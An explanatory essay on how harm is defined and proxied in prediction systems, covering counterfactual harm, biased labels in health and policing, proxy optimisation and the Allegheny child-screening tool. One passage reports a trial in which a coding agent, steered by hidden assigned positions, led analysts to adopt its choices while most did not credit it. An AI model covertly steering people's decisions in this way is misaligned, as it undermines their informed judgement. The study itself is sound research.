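*Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines the amount of harm as max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}, where d is the default utility, u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) is the utility of the outcome under an alternative action. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest figure is used. The harm can't exceed the gap between the default and the actual outcome. For example, if the default is the customary tip of $20, a customer who has $30 in cash and leaves $1 harms the waiter by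 $19, even though she could have given him $29 more. If she had only $5, the harm would be $4, because $5 is the most she could have left.

On this definition, the default for the two treatments is being cured, because such effective treatments exist. Treatment 2 therefore harms all 200 patients it kills. Half of them would have died of the disease, but the treatment killed them first, a case of pre-emption. Treatment 1 also harms people. Of the 200 who die after receiving it, 160 would have survived on treatment 2, so giving them treatment 1 instead caused their deaths. The other 40 would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 1 therefore harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues put these figures at 0% and 10%.

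Saying that treatment 1 harms patients for whom it merely fails to work sounds odd, and Richens and colleagues object to it. They point out that medical researchers normally describe a drug's harms by comparing it with a placebo, not with the best possible treatment for each individual. But their own figure for treatment 2 leaves out 100 people whom the treatment killed. Both objections seem fair, and a hospital might reasonably want to know all of these numbers.

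The two definitions can also give different results when several people act. In another case from the appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second sniper shoots him because the officer did not. The soldier would have died either way, so on the counterfactual definition the officer did not harm him. The causal definition lets us hold fixed that the first sniper never fired. A rescue would then have worked, so the officer's decision harmed the soldier. Most people would probably agree with Richens and colleagues that the officer did not harm him.

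In a second counterexample, Alice steals money from Bob's account and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. If the default is the balance Bob started with, he does not end up below it, so the theft did not harm him under the causal definition.

To get the answer they want in this case, and in the case of the stolen golf clubs, Richens and colleagues use an extended formula that counts only some of an action's effects and leaves out Alice's influence on what Eve does. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because nothing in the theory determines which effects to leave out. Two stories in the appendix support the objection. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. The stories have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues leave out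 the effect on Eve in the first and include it in the second, based on their moral judgement that Alice harmed Bob only in the first.

### The baseline is a value judgement

Both definitions require someone to supply a utility function and either a baseline or a default. The table shows how many patients per 1,000 are harmed for each possible choice, using the same three hidden traits. The first three columns of figures use Richens and colleagues' formula, and the last uses Beckers and colleagues' definition.

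| What patients get | Baseline: no treatment | Baseline: treatment 1 | Baseline: treatment 2 | Default: being cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 300 | 400 | 460 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Treatment 2 | 100 | 160 | 0 | 200 |

If treatment 2 is the baseline, treatment 1 becomes the more harmful one, although no fact about any patient has changed. If the default utility in the last column were that of death, nobody could fall below it, so every figure in that column would be zero.

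Beckers and colleagues think no treatment is a bad baseline, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. They add that this baseline would make doing nothing preferable to treatment 2. That follows if the hospital cares only about minimising harm, but Richens and colleagues weigh harm against utility. On their rule, doing nothing scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so doing nothing scores higher only if λ is greater than 3. The objection still applies to any system whose only goal is to reduce harm. For example, a council could ensure that no pupil suffered by losing a place on its youth programme by never offering any places, but this would not help any pupil.

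Richens and colleagues do not claim that one baseline suits every case. A passer-by with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated has failed to benefit him, so the baseline is no treatment. A doctor who does the same when clinical guidelines require treatment 1 has harmed him, so the baseline is treatment 1. What separates the doctor from the passer-by is an obligation, and a causal model contains no information about who owes what to whom. The same goes for a caseworker who moves a child from a violent home to a mediocre foster family. Compared with staying at home the child may be better off, and compared with the care that the state owed her she may be worse off. (Developers of safeguards for AI agents often use abstention, meaning that the agent does nothing, as the baseline.)

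Some philosophers conclude that claims about harm are always comparative. Alastair Norcross holds that we can say only that an act is worse for someone than one alternative and better than another. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the ordinary claim that an act simply harms a person. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that the practical question at hand determines which alternatives are relevant. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, denies that appeals to context or contrast can rescue the counterfactual account. System designers don't need to wait for this debate to be settled, because even if some acts simply are harmful, they must still specify the comparison in any software that calculates harm by comparing outcomes.

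The choice of utility function is a value judgement too. The treatment example counts only survival, so a patient who recovers with brain damage gets the same utility as one who recovers fully. People often praise the counterfactual account for its neutrality about what makes a life go well, but De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is illusory and is the source of the account's problems with pre-emption and failing to benefit. Somebody must also decide whose utility to use. Beckers and colleagues normally use the affected person's, but they suggest that the parent's might be right when a parent refuses a child ice cream.

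Statisticians have disputed whether medicine should use counterfactual harm at all. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast it with *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a treatment gives a patient lower expected utility than no treatment would, given what the doctor knows about that patient. On this definition neither treatment in the example is harmful, because each raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 80%, which an ordinary trial can show. They also question a common reading of "first, do no harm" that gives more weight to withholding treatment from a patient it would kill than to treating a patient it would save, although each decision saves one life. The difference in weight comes from regarding treatment as an action and non-treatment as doing nothing. In a *Rejoinder* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the two approaches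 lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. Judging interventionist harm still requires a utility function and an alternative to compare the treatment with.

A baseline that moves can also cause trouble. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
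|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better outcome than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones. A hospital that started with no treatment and switched whenever a new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed would end up with weak antibiotics, even though at least two thirds of its patients would have done better with no treatment. The average rank is 3.5 for every option, so comparing averages would not have favoured any switch.

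This is a good argument against counting the people harmed relative to a baseline that changes with current practice. It has less force against Richens and colleagues' rule with a fixed baseline, because that rule gives each option a single score, and a ranking by a single score cannot form a cycle. Researchers still compare pairs of actions. For example, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "harm rate" as the share of individuals who would have done better under another action, even though that action is worse on average.

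### Why a formal definition is still useful

Beckers and colleagues argue that the formulas are useful even though they need value judgements as inputs, because automated systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm. Lawmakers also rely on the word. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and the Commission acknowledged that stakeholders wanted a definition.

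Most machine-learning systems pursue objectives that depend only on what actually happens. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any such objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that would make a system maximising it choose needlessly harmful actions, even if its developers retrain it. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely. They also applied their formula to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from trial data, with a zero dose as the baseline. Lowering the dose from the one with the greatest average effect could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have fared without the drug, but a doctor who looked only at average effects would not know there was a trade-off.

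A formal definition can also help people see what they disagree about. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but Bob, the car's driver, is allowed ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer considers two options, hitting the fence or the vehicle, and says that the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob considers a third option, in which the car alerts him and he swerves clear. By writing down their models, both sides can see that they agree about the injury but disagree about whether a warning belonged among the options. A court could investigate that question by asking how fast Bob can react.

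## When a recorded event stands in for the bad outcome

A council can agree on a harm and a baseline and still have no record of the harm. Suppose the council most wants to prevent serious violence among the town's pupils. Its files record school exclusions, arrests and hospital visits, and the model will have to learn from one of these.

*Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures the concept its users care about. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea for psychological tests in 1955. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so no single comparison can prove that an anxiety test works, and researchers combine several checks. For a measure of violence, they would ask whether it covers the kinds of violence the council has in mind, whether it agrees with other evidence such as pupils' own reports, and whether it mostly tracks something else, such as family income. Zhang and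 Coston cite Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who apply this approach to prediction systems and urge designers to state their measurement assumptions openly.

Ordinary accuracy tests do not check construct validity, because the labels for the unseen test cases come from the same register as the training labels. A model could predict exclusions perfectly and still predict violence poorly.

A proxy can measure the right outcome badly, as hospital visits after fights do when a pupil hides a broken finger from his parents. It can also reflect a different value. Heads also exclude pupils for swearing and disrupting lessons, so a model that predicts exclusions partly serves the aim of orderly classrooms. The council can tell these faults apart by imagining perfect records. Complete records of injuries from fights would remove most of the objection to using hospital visits, but faultless exclusion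 records would still include exclusions for swearing, so the council would need a different target.

### Health costs and health needs

A well-known example of a faulty proxy comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra help to people with complex needs. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost were automatically considered for the program, and those from the 55th to the 96th might join if their doctor agreed.

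The data came from one large teaching hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients who had the same score, using the number of active chronic conditions and readings such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, an average of about 4.8 compared with 3.8.

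The algorithm predicted costs as its developers intended, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, largely because they had less access to care. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect on places with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to any algorithm in advance, so the result does not show what a corrected algorithm would achieve, although news reports sometimes describe it that way.

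In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same inputs but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced that excess by 84%.

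*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* lists this case under "label bias", meaning the use of a biased proxy in place of the ideal target. The term covers two faults of cost as a measure of need. Unequal access to care distorts it, and even with equal access it would depend on prices, so a patient with a stable condition and an expensive drug could rank above one with worsening heart failure and cheap pills. For an insurer that mainly wants to control spending, however, cost is close to the ideal target.

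Chronic conditions are a better target for a programme meant to help sick people, but they are still a proxy. A condition counts only once a doctor has diagnosed it, so patients with poor access to care may have uncounted illnesses. A simple count also gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure. Another suggestion from the study, quoted in Healthcare Dive, is to look for patients with the most medical encounters for their chronic conditions, because the programme works by improving how those conditions are managed. This target would favour patients the programme can help, who may not be the sickest.

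### Arrests and offences

A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial may want to know whether that person will commit another crime, but court records show arrests. Before an offence leads to an arrest, somebody usually has to report it or an officer has to see it, and the police then have to identify a suspect and decide to act. They also sometimes arrest the wrong person.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 young men, and 200 in each commit an offence this year. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 30% of its offenders, compared with 10% in the second. That makes 60 arrests in the first district and 20 in the second. A model trained on these arrests will rate young men in the first district as three times as risky, and a test against next year's arrests will confirm the ratings if the patrols stay the same.

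Drug offences come close to this. In a 2020 report, the American Civil Liberties Union found that Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as White Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national survey. The estimate suggested that drug use was spread across the city, but the arrests were concentrated in a few poor and mostly non-White areas. They then ran a published predictive policing algorithm on the arrest records and found that it would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents.

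Many researchers consider arrests for violence more trustworthy than other arrests, because victims report violence and police have less discretion about whether to respond. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using police records of violent incidents in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016. The chance that an offence led to an arrest varied greatly by place and type of crime. It also differed between Black and White offenders, but the size and even the direction of that difference depended on the crime. An analyst therefore can't correct for it by lowering every Black defendant's predicted risk by the same amount. The records also omit violence that nobody reported to the police, which victim surveys suggest is a large share of all violence.

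Better recording would not resolve the other objection to arrests. A tool that predicts "any new arrest" treats marijuana possession and armed robbery alike. Even a perfect record of who possessed marijuana would say little about danger to the public, which is what many judges have in mind when they see a high score. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool, reduces this problem by scoring new violent arrests separately. (Placement in foster care has a similar weakness as a label for danger to a child, because an agency's own decision produces it.)

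### Sepsis and the moving definition

With arrests, the difficulty is mostly in observing offences, since people generally know what an offence is. Experts have used several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection that no single test detects. An older definition required a suspected infection and at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. In 2016 an international task force proposed requiring evidence that organs were failing. Someone with bad flu can easily meet the older definition without meeting the newer one. Hospitals also record sepsis in billing codes, which depend on what doctors write down and what insurers pay for.

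The older definition makes sense if the worst mistake is to miss an early case, and the newer one if the aim is to find patients at high risk of dying. The choice also affects whether treatment seems to be improving. Chanu Rhee and colleagues (2017) studied 409 American hospitals in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data*. In insurance claims, sepsis cases rose by about 10% a year between 2009 and 2014, and the death rate among them fell by 7% a year. Under fixed clinical criteria, the number of cases barely changed over the same period, and the death rate fell by about 3% a year.

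A hospital could easily misread a falling death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis as the success of a warning system. Suppose that 100 patients are diagnosed and 20 of them die. The hospital then installs an alarm, which prompts doctors to diagnose another 50 patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies. The death rate has dropped from 20% to 14%, but the alarm may not have saved anyone.

The moment sepsis begins matters too. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested a model made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, on about 77,000 hospital stays. When they counted predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better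 than chance, when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so 53% is the relevant figure for a nurse who wants a warning that the doctors don't already have.

### Who picks the proxy

The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed mostly began with data that somebody else had collected, rather than defining a construct, designing a test for it and then collecting data, as textbooks on measurement describe. Guerdan and colleagues call this *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. The data scientists might swap one recorded outcome for another, as CarCorp's team did, or combine several into one.

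Guerdan and colleagues know of only two software systems designed to help people choose a prediction target, whereas many toolkits check a model for unfairness after someone has chosen the target. A toolkit that compared predicted with actual costs for Black and White patients would have found little wrong with the hospital algorithm.

AI agents can now influence the choice as well. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the randomised trial behind the 92% figure that Zhang and Coston cite. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to spend about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had never defined "productivity". An analyst could measure it as crop yield per hectare, which favours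 farms that get the most from their land, or as yield per unit of operating cost, which favours farms that spend little.

The analysts also had to choose how to make the comparison, which farms to cover, and whether to give large farms more weight. Without their knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each decision, and its instructions were to argue honestly for that option. Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston's 92% covers only the choice of outcome measure.

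The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the options assigned for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

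In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, Cornelißen (2026) lists several limits of the trial. It used one task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts were new to farming and might resist the agent more in a field they know. Following the agent was not a mistake in itself, since both options were defensible. Most agents have no hidden instructions to take a side, but when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many councils used the same agent, they could end up with the same proxy without any of them debating it.

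### When maximising a proxy does harm

A flawed proxy may still rank people well enough to be useful. It becomes more dangerous when an organisation tries to maximise or minimise the proxy itself. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth builds on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell to examine when this leads to worse results, judged by what people really care about.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of *n* features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all of them, while the proxy depends on only some. Higher values of any feature use more resources, which are limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a process settles at the highest achievable proxy value, every feature that the proxy omits has fallen to its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to increase a feature that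 the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy further.

Neth's example has two features, x and y. For the youth programme, x could stand for school attendance and y for pupils' safety outside school. True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither feature can fall below 0, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which gives a true utility of about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the programme started with both features at 3, but a rise from 4 if both started at 2, even though the programme now neglects safety completely.

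Neth calls the condition that separates these cases *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would. A weaker condition, *Minimal Balance*, requires only that the best feasible states keep some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best result (in the example, about 6.64, with both features at 3.32), but it may still improve on the present. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a different condition, which Neth rejects partly because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

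The result depends heavily on the minimum values. If the programme had to keep y at 2 or above, maximising x would give x = 4, y = 2 and a true utility of 6, which is no worse than at the start, when both features were 3. A council that can't include safety in its target can therefore still limit the damage by guaranteeing a minimum level of safety.

These results apply to the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. The model also leaves out uncertainty and other people's reactions. It doesn't describe a council that uses a score once to fill 100 places. It comes much closer to describing one that pays its mentors according to attendance and has them spend more of their time on attendance every year.

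One could reply that every measurement needs some proxy. Chronic conditions stand in for illness, a blood test stands in for the state of an organ, and a caseworker who distrusts scores still judges a family by what she can see in an hour. Neth accepts much of this, since true utility is usually too complicated to write down and a proxy can improve matters in the short run. Neth's argument is against maximising a fixed proxy indefinitely, and it still allows using one with restraint.

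Neth considers several forms of restraint. Using several proxies helps, but all of them may omit the same thing if nobody can measure it. Changing the proxy as conditions change works in theory but requires knowing how much each feature matters at each point. The most practical option is to stop when things get worse and look for a better proxy. Somebody must notice the decline, though, and it may be delayed or have other causes. The town could interview a random sample of pupils every year, including some whom the model rates as low risk, and stop paying mentors for attendance if more of those pupils said they felt unsafe.

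## A county's changing definition of danger to children

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a prediction model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on calls to its child-protection hotline. The county includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million residents. It published its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and gave data to critics, so there is an unusually full public record of how it defined a bad outcome and later redefined it.

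When somebody reports a worry about a child, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse or severe neglect, so they have a choice only about other reports, most of which allege less severe neglect. Between April 2010 and May 2016 they closed 52% of some 116,000 such reports without a full investigation. The tool now gives them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on county records such as earlier referrals, jail bookings and mental health care. Screeners could already look up these records but did not always have time to read them.

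### Two outcomes and one number

In *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017) write that they would ideally have predicted what they call latent risk, the chance that a child will come to harm if nobody intervenes. No records show this risk, because the county had investigated about half of the reports and acted on what it found.

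They considered several substitutes. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are objective, but in almost five years only 21 children died or suffered critical injuries more than 50 days after a call about them, which is too few to train a model. Confirmed maltreatment was another candidate, but the state had no very meaningful definition of "confirmed" for the reports that screeners can close.

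The developers chose to predict whether, within two years of the call, children whose reports the screeners had closed would be referred again, and whether children whose reports they had investigated would be placed in foster care. They intended the first prediction to identify families whom the county could safely spare an investigation, and the second to find the children in greatest need. They predicted long-term risk rather than the immediate crisis because screeners already concentrated on what the caller had said, so a low score did not mean that a child was safe at the time of the call.

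Each model sorted children into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 put a child in the 5% with the highest predicted risk. The screener saw only the highest score that any child in the report had received from either model. If an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new referral, and a younger child scored 7 and 11, the screener would see 15 and could not tell from that number which child or outcome it referred to.

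Showing the higher of the two scores involves a judgement about how bad each outcome is, because it treats a child in the top 30% for risk of another referral the same as a child in the top 30% for risk of entering foster care. The outcomes were also not equally common, since about 53% of the children in closed reports were referred again within two years, while 13% of those in investigated reports entered foster care.

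For the most serious cases the county used only the removal score. Above a certain level the screener had to send an investigator unless a supervisor overruled the requirement. The county set that level to catch as many deaths and near-deaths as it could, and the rule would have covered 60 of 123 such cases while flagging 24% of all referrals. (Many of these events had happened before the referral or at about the same time, so the rule could not have prevented them all.)

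In the flagged group, 22% of cases were followed by a removal within two years, compared with 9% in the next group down, which the county labelled "high" risk. But new referrals were less common in the flagged group, at 47% compared with 55%.

### Why the county dropped new referrals

The second version, introduced in late 2018, predicted only removal. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. New referrals had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect than removals did, and a high re-referral score could simply mean that separated parents were fighting over custody and kept reporting each other. Screeners thought cases with high re-referral scores seemed less suitable for investigation. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral score added nothing to the removal score. Incoming calls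 were also the most racially unequal step in the process, so a model that predicted calls gave too much weight to Black children.

Most of these are objections to construct validity, on the grounds that a phone call is a poor measure of danger. They are good objections, and the county found some of them only by using the tool. But the re-referral model was also the part meant to spare families needless investigations. After the county dropped it, the target variable included only the most drastic official response to danger. The county then had to protect families' interest in being left alone in other ways, such as through its choice of threshold.

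The county also changed the rules around the score. If any child scored 18 or more and the report included a child aged 16 or under, the screener now saw "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The default was to investigate, and a supervisor who disagreed had to write down why. A "Low-Risk Protocol" recommended closing reports with low scores and no young children. It covered only 4% of referrals at first, but the county later extended it to scores of up to 12 if every child was at least seven.

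The county's description of the outcome has also shifted. Its April 2024 research summary refers to safety problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page instead describes the score as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The developers chose removal as a proxy for harm, but a parent who reads the page would reasonably think that the county had records of harm to train the tool on.

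### Why removal is partly the agency's own decision

An investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and decides with a supervisor whether to open a case. If they think a child is in immediate danger that they cannot resolve any other way, a court may order the child's removal. A removal therefore reflects what officials found and what they decided to do about it. A child whose abuse nobody discovers gets the same label, "not removed", as a child who is safe. If an investigator misjudges a family and a court agrees, a prediction of that mistaken removal counts as correct.

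Removal also depends on what else the county can offer. Two mothers with the same drinking problem could get different labels because one found a place in a treatment programme and the other joined a waiting list.

The developers partly addressed this problem of decision dependence by training the second version only on reports that the county had investigated. The score therefore estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates, which is a clearer target than removal under whatever decisions followed the report. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence their view of a family. But it influences which families they visit, and officials can remove a child only from a family they know about.

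Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that a model trained on removals might predict how the system responds to a family instead of the danger to the child. They tested this by looking for a measure of harm that the agency did not control.

### The check against hospital records

For the first version, the developers matched the county's referrals with records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Of the children whose highest removal score was 20, 3.14% had been to the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those whose highest score was 1. The rates for accidental falls, which should have less to do with parents, were much closer, at 5.25% and 3.79%. These figures are encouraging, but some of the injuries came before the referral that produced the score, so they show an association rather than a successful forecast.

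For the second version, they counted hospital visits *after* a referral and compared high-risk referrals with the rest. The results are given as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the two groups have the same odds.

| Group | Any injury | Abusive injury | Suicide or self-harm | Cancer |
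|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black children | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Non-Black children | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

Children with high scores were more likely to be injured later, so the tool predicts more than the agency's habits. The developers point out that this link is weaker for Black children on every measure. Officials may have removed some Black children at a lower level of danger, which would make removal a less accurate measure of danger for them. Or Black children outside the high-risk group may also have had many injuries, which would lower the odds ratio even if removals were equally justified. Either explanation is consistent with the odds ratios.

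The developers included cancer as a placebo test, because bad parenting does not cause it and a good score should be unrelated to it. The relationship was weak across all children, and the developers concluded that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. But among non-Black children the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abusive injury, and its confidence interval excludes 1. This may be chance, since childhood cancer is rare, or high-scoring families may use this hospital more often for all sorts of reasons. The ratio for any injury is also higher than the one for abusive injury, which is odd if the score specifically identifies abuse.

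Hospital records are an imperfect standard. Most of the scored reports allege neglect, but hospital records rarely show that a child goes hungry or misses school. Doctors also have to judge whether abuse caused an injury, and several studies have found that they are more likely to suspect abuse when the child is Black.

### The values that auditors found in the design

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by Gerchick and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, examined a slightly updated form of the second version using data and model weights that the county supplied. The auditors argue that choices the developers treated as technical were policy choices. They first cite a footnote in the 2017 report, where the developers describe a cut-off for selecting predictors as "rather arbitrary". They then identify three values in the design, which they call "risky by association",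 "the more data the better" and "marked in perpetuity".

The county gives a whole household the highest score of any child in it. In the auditors' example, somebody reports a concern about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has two siblings, a ten-year-old who scores 10 and a fifteen-year-old who scores 18. The fifteen-year-old's score places the family under the High-Risk Protocol, although the five-year-old has one of the lowest scores.

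About 15% of children score 18 to 20, but about 24% of referrals fall under the protocol because it uses the highest child's score in each report. When the auditors scored children individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households (those with at least one person in the report whom the county had recorded as Black) were "high risk", compared with 20% of non-Black households. The difference remained between households of the same size, so the number of children does not fully explain it.

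Scoring households is defensible because investigators visit a whole home rather than one child, the county already required staff to assess every child in a report, and staff said the choice of which child to record as the "victim" was somewhat arbitrary. But it changes the predicted outcome from danger to a particular child to danger to any child in the home. The developers mostly reported accuracy for individual children, which does not match how screeners use the tool, and the auditors found that the tool sometimes performed worse when measured by household. Even among children with the top score, fewer than half were later removed from their homes.

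The second and third values concern the data. The developers left out race but used records that correlate with it. In 27% of Black households, at least one person had a history with juvenile probation, compared with 9% of non-Black households. For the county jail, the figures were 65% and 40%. Some predictors record whether a person was *ever* in one of these systems, so a mother who spent a night in jail at 19 is still counted at 40, even if she was never convicted. A record of mental health care for the alleged perpetrator could raise a child's score by up to three points. The county has such records only for people who use public services, so a family with private insurance can get the same treatment without affecting its score.

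These predictors added very little accuracy. When the auditors retrained the model without the juvenile probation data, its ranking accuracy fell from 0.739 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance. Leaving out all the "ever in" predictors had the same effect. Accuracy is therefore not a reason to prefer a model that counts a teenager's probation against the family forever over one that is about as accurate without doing so. This criticism is hard to rebut, but the 33% and 20% figures are more ambiguous because they don't show how much danger the children in those households were in. The auditors also say they were not trying to establish whether the tool is fair.

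### The ethical case for using it

Before the launch, the county commissioned a review from two ethicists. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate, and that *not* using the most accurate measure of risk would raise significant ethical issues. Their main argument is that screeners decide about these families every day with or without a score, and that unaided screeners also make mistakes, stigmatise families and treat races differently. A critic therefore has to show that the tool is worse than unaided screeners, not just that it makes errors.

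They also gave weight to when the county would calculate the score. Scoring every child at birth would mean searching the records of families about whom nobody had complained, whereas a call provides at least some reason to look. (The county later introduced a separate model that sorts the families of newborns by their predicted risk of removal, in order to decide which services to offer them.)

On race, Dare and Gambrill contrasted the tool with predictive policing. They argued that police who search young Black men because other police searched them before are repeating an injustice and doing nothing to prevent the next one. A high score in Allegheny County leads a professional to look more closely at the family and, they expected, to help. This distinction is reasonable if families experience the visit as help, but weaker if they see it as a threat, which they may because an investigation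 can end with the loss of a child.

The reviewers approved the tool on the condition that the county train its staff, restrict access to the scores, monitor the tool, provide services that work and not use the tool to save money. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2017) accepted most of these conditions but replied that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, because screeners could already see the same records. It also described the reviewers as independent, although the 2017 methodology report lists both of them in the consortium that won the contract to build the tool.

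Whether the most accurate tool is best also depends on what it predicts. The tool may predict removal better than any caseworker can. The hospital records were meant to establish whether it is also better at detecting danger, but they settled this only in part.

### What happened to racial gaps

The most detailed evidence in the tool's favour comes from Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), which compared 79,725 discretionary reports from before and after the launch. Before the launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. This gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards. The gap among reports with similar features and the same score shrank by 3.1 points, about half its original size.

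The gap in removals within three months also narrowed. For this outcome, Rittenhouse and colleagues had a comparison group, the allegations of abuse that the county must investigate whatever the score. Relative to this group, the gap fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, though the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Most of the change occurred among high-risk reports, where the default is to investigate. The difference in how a screener treated Black and White families also varied less from one screener to another.

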